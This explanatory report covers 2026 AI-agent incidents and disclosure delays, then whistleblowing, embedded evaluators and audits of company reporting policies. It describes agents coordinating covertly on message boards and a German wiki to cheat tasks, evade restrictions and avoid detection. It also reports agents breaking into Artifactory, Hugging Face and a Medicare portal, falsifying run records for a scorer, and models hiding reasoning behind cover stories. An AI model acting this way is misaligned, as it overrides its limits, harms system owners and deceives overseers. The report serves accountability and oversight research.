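In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and these grew into a message board. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, as well as some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. Responders then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the program, so they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the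 internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the advice on 27 June is easier to understand given that ExploitGym is a hacking test, in which an agent that scans a network may appear to be doing its assigned task.

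The bigger failure was that word of the message board did not get from the people who found it to the people who could have halted the tests. Responders identified the board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that when it repaired Artifactory in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On 6 July, the day after responders found the administrator-level break-in, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Security teams know how to handle a software vulnerability, and the vendor is the obvious recipient. The report that the agents habitually helped one another get around restrictions had no such obvious recipient, so it never reached OpenAI's leaders.

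### What the August reports covered

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The three researchers had far more access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

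They also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own runs because they believed the test's automatic scorer would read them. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Developers rely on such records to find out what happened, so an investigator may have to check whether the agent has altered them.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. Its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were also out of scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thinks the researchers did a good job but that what OpenAI knew and when is still an open question. OpenAI's own report gives part of the answer, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report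 before publication or try to confirm its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, and their candour about this makes the report more credible. Still, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is less independent than one with a legal right to enter.

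### California's view of the threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

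Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, replied that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener may be right, but he is judging his own bill, and nobody can test a law that never took effect. He had sounded more satisfied with SB 53 in July, when KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that he still thought it was strong, though he did not consider the work finished.

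KQED also says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym measured hacking. Some agents falsified their records, so the law's deception provision arguably applied. OpenAI could answer that small falsifications aimed at a test's scorer did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Snow gave his opinion 16 days before the researchers published their finding about the records, so he may not have considered this argument.

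The authorities heard about the attack even though California law did not require a report. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. OpenAI also notified the European AI Office.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

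The Australian government didn't notice. OpenAI found the break-in later, while reviewing old agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event. (In California the dates were 18 June and 9 September, which gives the same interval.)

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November at a senator's request. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can send cybersecurity tips. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, after a weekend. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute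 heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI's email.

The email's wording may have added to the delay. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. This described the flaw accurately, but the model had also used the flaw to read internal files. That made the incident a break-in by a foreign company's agent, which a government would want its senior officials to know about immediately. A tip line for vulnerabilities was a poor place to report a break-in, though a reasonable one for reporting a flaw. OpenAI could also have telephoned the agency or written to the national cyber authorities. It had already promised Canada's police direct contacts after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

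Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in telling the government, but also said the investigation would look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The two weeks between the email and the announcement were partly useful, because publishing the news before fixing the portal might have invited others to attack it.

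### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of edits at more than 15,000. Other reports refer to more than 18,000 posts.

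One of the site's moderators, who began removing pages in June, was probably the first person to notice something wrong. On 19 June an agent warned the others about the clean-up and suggested a backup page, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation. A moderator can delete unwanted pages without finding out who is behind them. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, but anyone can put a company's name in a username.

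In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety charity Nightingale, and her fellow researchers found the pages while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI first learned of the wiki. Reuters reported that officials had learned of it some weeks before the story appeared. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the researchers suggest June, because internet addresses associated with OpenAI visited the site that month and the number of posts then fell sharply. This is suggestive, but the number might also have fallen because a training run ended or the moderator was deleting posts.

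Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* relays a more serious claim by Reuters that executives chose to keep quiet during the fallout from the Hugging Face attack, and that staff who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It also says the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack and did not belong in its report on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had considered the wiki an instance of misalignment similar to others in its safety reports, which implies that someone had assessed the case before the story appeared.

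This explanation also shows how a company's choice of label can keep a report internal. The owner of a website is an obvious recipient of a report about an incident there, but if OpenAI regards the event as an example of how models sometimes behave, researchers may discuss it in general terms in a later publication and nobody has to tell the owner. By 8 September OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, and the Commission was looking into it, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Euronews reporting.

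### US government sites and other developers' cases

By 25 September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents probed US government websites during the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Probing a site means testing it for weaknesses, not necessarily getting in.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The owners of those systems would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the news about Hugging Face may well have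 prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

Meta disclosed a similar case at about the same time as Anthropic. Google's case became public later, although it happened earlier than most. During a test in May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies without being told to, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian report on the Australian break-in. That report counts Google as at least the fourth major developer to admit such a case in 2026.

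### How long each step took

The delay between an event and a warning includes at least the time the developer takes to find out what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell somebody. The table shows these two times separately where the dates allow. Australian dates are in local time.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Developer told the affected party | Public heard | Delay in detection | Delay in telling the affected party | Event to public |
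|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 9 days | Same day | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| German wiki | Late May and June | June or some weeks before September | Unclear | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters | Unclear | Unclear | About 14 weeks |
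| US government sites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September, from OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| Google's three break-ins | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September | Unclear | Unclear | Under 5 months |

OpenAI was slow to recognise what was happening in the Hugging Face case, but it told Hugging Face soon after it did. The nine-day figure understates the detection delay because it counts from the first break-in at Hugging Face. The delay was about eight weeks if counted from the first internal sighting of the message board and forbidden internet access, around 26 May.

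The Medicare case had long delays of both kinds, and the notice then took another nine days to move up through the Australian government. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened only the first delay. Shortening the second would have required a rule that staff contact a system's owner as soon as they find evidence of a break-in, and fixing the third was up to Services Australia.

If the researchers are right about June, OpenAI discovered the activity on the wiki at least 66 days before the public learned of it. According to Reuters, the gap was some weeks. Either way, a failure to detect the activity can't explain the whole delay.

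### Whether the delays were justified

OpenAI mainly attributes the late discoveries to the amount of material it has to search. It found the Medicare break-in during a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Most of those runs are harmless, and an agent that finds a way into a database may leave a record much like that of an agent with permission to use it. Such a search could plausibly take weeks, but that only explains the time until 12 August. OpenAI knew about the portal by then, and it took at least four more weeks to send an email about it.

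Developers can also say that early facts mislead, and the Hugging Face case supports them. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, and it described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it explained that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, not in stealing answers, so the first statement had the motive slightly wrong.

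These corrections justify delaying a complete account, but not a warning. To close the hole, an organisation needs to know which of its servers was broken into, when and how, but not the agent's motive. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions on the day it formed them and had to correct some details later, without any apparent harm. It could likewise have sent Services Australia a short warning in August and a fuller explanation when it was ready. Sam Altman has more or less accepted this criticism, saying of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

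Critics think the problem goes beyond speed. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI tends to disclose incidents only after outsiders find them. They add that OpenAI refused to answer members of Congress who asked about other incidents.

The charge fits the wiki case best, because OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters had published the researchers' findings. It partly fits the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the attack first but didn't know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified itself within a day of finding out. But Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI probably couldn't have stayed anonymous for long.

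The Medicare case is an exception because OpenAI found the break-in itself and reported it to the Australian government, which hadn't noticed it. But OpenAI sent the email less than a week after the wiki story, while it was under heavy criticism for its silence. The timing suggests that public pressure may have sped up the report, but the released messages come from the Australian side and can't show why OpenAI wrote when it did. OpenAI's internal emails from August and early September would settle this, but outsiders haven't seen them.

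### Cases that nobody has reported

These cases are a poor guide to how often agents break into systems, because each became known for a particular reason. Hugging Face is a technology company with good monitoring. The agents on DseWiki wrote on pages that anyone could read. The Medicare break-in became known because OpenAI searched its old records. If an agent copied files from a small dental practice and the agent's developer never checked its old records, probably nobody would know.

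In July, KQED named Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers as companies that had not revealed similar events, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. Meta disclosed a case within days. Google's case had already happened in May but became public later. By September, The Indian Express had also listed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies whose agents were linked to breaches.

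The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, for a similar reason. Suppose ten break-ins happen in June, and developers find five within a month and the other five only after a year. Anyone who collects the known cases in September will see only the five short delays, because the other break-ins haven't been found yet, and will conclude that developers usually find out within a month.

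A company may disclose more cases than others because it looks harder for them. OpenAI accounts for most of the known incidents, and it has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, KJZZ reports. A developer that never reviewed its old runs would have fewer disclosed cases, even if its agents behaved worse.

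## When staff take concerns outside the company

Employees who take concerns outside the company may go to a regulator, but in 2026 some talked to independent evaluators, some resigned and published their reasons, and others spoke anonymously to journalists. The law generally gives these employees less protection than those who report to a public authority.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

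Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its contracts allowed it to cancel their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. *OpenAI open to federal safety testing* quotes a later post by Sam Altman, who wrote that OpenAI had voided both terms in May and had never used its right to cancel equity.

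In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. To create an anonymous way for staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
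3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest because it would sometimes protect a person who reveals a secret. OpenAI's current policy offers no such protection because it treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

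A month later, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower payments from the commission. If so, the agreements discouraged reports to the government as well as to the press.

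OpenAI had also recently fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner said the company searched his communications to find the alleged leak and objected to his telling outsiders, including a think tank, that advanced AI would probably become a government project. The blogger Mowshowitz, who discusses this account in *OpenAI #8*, had seen no denial of it, but it is Aschenbrenner's own version of his dismissal.

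### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

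The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, citing people who said the three fired researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. In a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also told NPR the employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

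The three employees give different accounts. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when, and that he received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

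Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on a commitment between several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, which required talking to outsiders. According to the three researchers' open letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the letter describes outside contacts as taking place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

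Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She writes that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting work and that IT did not remove it when she asked. By her account, her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and to its safety committees and advisers. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, ensure its models remain monitorable and let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

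### What outsiders can check

The dismissals, the letter and OpenAI's statements are on record, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed that Korbak was its contact for METR. Nearly everything else depends on someone's unverified account. OpenAI has not released its investigation, the rules it says the employees broke or a description of the information it says they mishandled. The employees have not released their messages to METR or any correspondence showing that a board member or executive approved their outside contacts. Doing so might breach confidentiality. METR, which must have received some of the messages, declined to comment.

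OpenAI's statements are hard to assess because they treat three people as a group, so a reader can't tell which allegation applies to whom. The phrase "beyond their work with an outside evaluation group" could refer only to Wang and the inbox, or it could mean that Korbak or Balesni did something serious that nobody has mentioned publicly.

Criticism alone probably didn't cause the dismissals. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. OpenAI evidently tolerated these statements, which makes contact with outsiders a more likely cause. That is roughly what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. This doesn't establish whether the contact broke a rule.

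OpenAI says the policies were clear, but according to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and staff were developing internal policies as it went on. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general ban on sharing confidential information but no written rule on what its contact could tell an evaluator who already had access to confidential records. The approval that Balesni describes is similarly ambiguous, because an executive who supports talks with other organisations has not necessarily approved every document sent to them.

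OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing more. This is a good argument against telling the public, but not against telling the employees. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them about any specific concerns. A letter naming the rule, the date and the information would let them answer the charge without revealing it to anyone else. If Korbak's account is accurate, he did not receive even that. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for.

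The dismissals may affect other staff whatever OpenAI's reasons were. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, but doesn't know what he said, can avoid the same mistake only by talking to METR less. The three say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, which is plausible, but they had already left the company when they said this.

### The evaluator as a recipient

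A third-party evaluator such as METR is outside both the company and the government. It has experts who can understand a technical concern and may be able to rerun a test, which a police force or a general labour agency usually can't. It also roughly fits the 2024 letter's description of an independent organisation with relevant expertise. However, it can't compel a developer to hand over records or reinstate an employee, and its access depends on an agreement with the company the employee wants to complain about.

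Such agreements became more important in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from their own offices. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing the finished model isn't enough because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring, procedures and norms. Staff know about those things, so an evaluator who can't talk freely to staff will miss some of them.

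OpenAI had already tried a small version that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

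### What OpenAI signed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Among them, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

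Apollo's role is the most relevant to an employee with a concern. Its team of six would spend four months assessing whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, testing and internal use among the areas the team would cover. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. An employee outside the approved group can't approach Apollo in confidence, because Apollo must involve OpenAI first.

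Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, when they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

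In the fictional Halden case, an evaluator on these terms could partly help the engineer. If she told it that the agent kept ignoring its limits, the evaluator could look for the same behaviour in the training records and publish what it found without relying on her account. But it couldn't do much about her manager's false safety form. An agreement about whether models subvert their developers doesn't cover whether a manager lied, and Halden would probably have to confirm her claim before the evaluator could publish it.

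Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge from September.

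In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

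The two statements conflict less than they seem to. A company's largest training run can be very valuable to an evaluator and still be only part of one model's training. An evaluator can't use it to tell whether models misbehaved during internal use, which Apollo also agreed to assess. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. But the pilot is ongoing, and OpenAI may widen the access.

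The dispute shows the value of one of Apollo's terms, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator has no legal power over OpenAI, so its main way to escalate a disagreement is to make it public. An employee who had spoken publicly about the same limits could have lost her job.

Anthropic has attracted less public argument over its terms. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions that METR published an assessment in November of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and that Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing described further steps the company had taken. An Anthropic employee can't tell from either fact whether she may approach an evaluator without permission.

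### Resignations, open letters and anonymous sources

Employees who don't trust an evaluator, or whose company doesn't have one, can try to reach the public.

| Route | Who hears | Detail the reporter can give | Main risk to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, and often the developer | Technical evidence within the agreed scope | The developer identifies her, or treats the contact as a leak |
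| Resignation with a public statement | The public and legislators | Opinions and general experience, but not secrets | Loss of salary and unvested equity |
| Open letter | The government or company it addresses, and the public | A shared demand, usually without incidents | Her name is on a public list |
| Anonymous press source | A journalist, then the public | Anything the source dares to reveal, though readers may see little of it | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company identifies her |

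Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, and giving up that money is some evidence that he is sincere. Legislators and other people outside the field took notice, and more resignations followed. The public can learn from such a warning how worried an insider is, but a legislator can't investigate a general warning the way she could investigate a skipped test.

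David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the time of the three dismissals. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and plan as carefully as those industries do. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct".

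Robinson described a serious weakness without revealing a trade secret, and his position made him credible. The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms presumably made this easier, since he no longer risked losing his vested shares by criticizing the company. However, people who resign lose access to the logs and meetings they relied on. If the company disputes their account or says it has fixed the problem, they can't check.

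An open letter spreads the risk over many people. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies (1,386 by Wang's count) signed one asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at those companies. If she is roughly right, the concern is too widespread to write off as the complaint of a few unhappy people. But a statement that so many people can agree on is unlikely to include what any one of them saw. Wang was dismissed, but that doesn't show that signing was dangerous, since over a thousand others signed too.

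People can tell reporters anonymously what they would not say under their own names. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of those models hid their reasoning, or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought training of new models should stop altogether.

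These claims are serious, but the report gives few dates, doesn't name the models and includes no logs. Some sources worked outside the two companies, and readers can't tell how many had seen the behaviour themselves. Two dozen people might each have witnessed a separate incident, or they might have heard about the same one. The companies did not deny the overall account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

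An anonymous disclosure can also harm people who had nothing to do with it. Wang, Korbak and Balesni felt they had to deny being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's less monitorable models. A leak about a specialised subject casts suspicion on the few employees who know most about it, whether or not they were the source.

### Confidentiality and its limits

AI companies have strong reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a competitor can get it for free by hearing it described. Evaluators increase this risk because they work with several developers. According to CNA, companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Security is an even stronger reason. Before OpenAI fixed the monitoring exploit that METR and Redwood found, publishing it would have shown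 attackers, and perhaps the agents themselves, how to avoid the monitors.

Researchers also need secrecy so that they can write "I think this model is dangerous" in a draft, and change their minds after another test, without the first version appearing in the news. If they expect leaks, they may stop writing such things down, and then neither the company's leaders nor a later investigator will know that anyone objected. This is at least part of what OpenAI means when it says its work requires "a high degree of trust".

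The people who decide what is confidential may themselves be the subject of a report. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. An employee who thinks the head of safety made a bad decision may now hesitate to say so to them, and an appeal to the board only helps if the directors hear about it from someone other than the executives involved. OpenAI did invite METR to investigate a very embarrassing attack, so Koch and his co-authors go too far when they argue that under voluntary self-policing a company will share only what it wants to. But OpenAI also set the limits of that investigation.

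Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to technical details and rarely justify hiding that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning. These reasons are also much weaker when the recipient is an evaluator bound to confidentiality. OpenAI already lets embedded assessors see source code, training data and unreleased models when their work requires it. A conversation with an engineer the company hasn't approved seems no more dangerous to its secrets than that access.

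Developers should let any employee tell an embedded evaluator about a safety problem without asking permission first. The evaluator would keep the employee's name from the company, protect technical secrets and check the claim against the records. This would take some control away from the developer, and an evaluator might occasionally hear more than it needed to. The evaluator would also need a wider scope than OpenAI has given Apollo, because it would have to investigate what managers did as well as what models did. If the evaluator confirmed a serious danger and the developer did nothing, the evaluator should be free to tell a regulator, since the report would otherwise stay private.

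## What surveys, audits and counts show

Developers publish very little about how their reporting channels have worked for the people who used them, though an employee deciding whether to report would want to know. Outsiders have therefore graded the written policies, questioned staff and counted the cases that became public.

### Grading the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, audits whistleblowing policies as part of a regular scorecard on AI companies. Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates that edition with evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

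The auditors look for 29 features of a good policy, such as a written acknowledgement within seven days or a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. They took most of these from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added some for AI. A company gets between 0 and 10 points for each feature, and 0 if the auditors find no information about it. The overall score is the average of five categories: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, checks on the system itself, and AI safety.

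Their information comes from public documents and from a questionnaire with 16 mostly multiple-choice questions on whistleblowing, which companies may skip.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Main evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on breaches of its scaling policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | The company's answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
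| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and the company's answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | The company's answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Published code of ethics |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.5 | No public policy found |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | No public policy found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | No public policy found |

Companies did worst on checks of the system, such as statistics on outcomes, record-keeping and outside certification. In 2026 only Meta earned any points in that category, for training its staff. No company in either edition earned points for monitoring retaliation during the 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI's policy of contacting some people who file reports 30 to 45 days after closing a case was evidently not enough to earn any.

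### How unpublished policies get their scores

The auditors judge a published policy by its text, but often have to rely on the company's description of an unpublished one. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most generous answer when asked whether their policies protect staff who go to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels fail. The Future of Life Institute gave each of them 10 points for protecting disclosure to the media. Anthropic then published its policy on breaches of its scaling policy, and its score for this feature fell to 0. OpenAI's score fell to 5, while Google's is still 10.

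OpenAI gave the same generous answer in 2026 and noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce the law. Its published policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. Outsiders can check OpenAI's answer against the policy, but they can't do this for Google's answer. Publishing a policy can therefore lower a company's score, although Anthropic roughly made up for this loss with the 10 points it gained for making its policy accessible.

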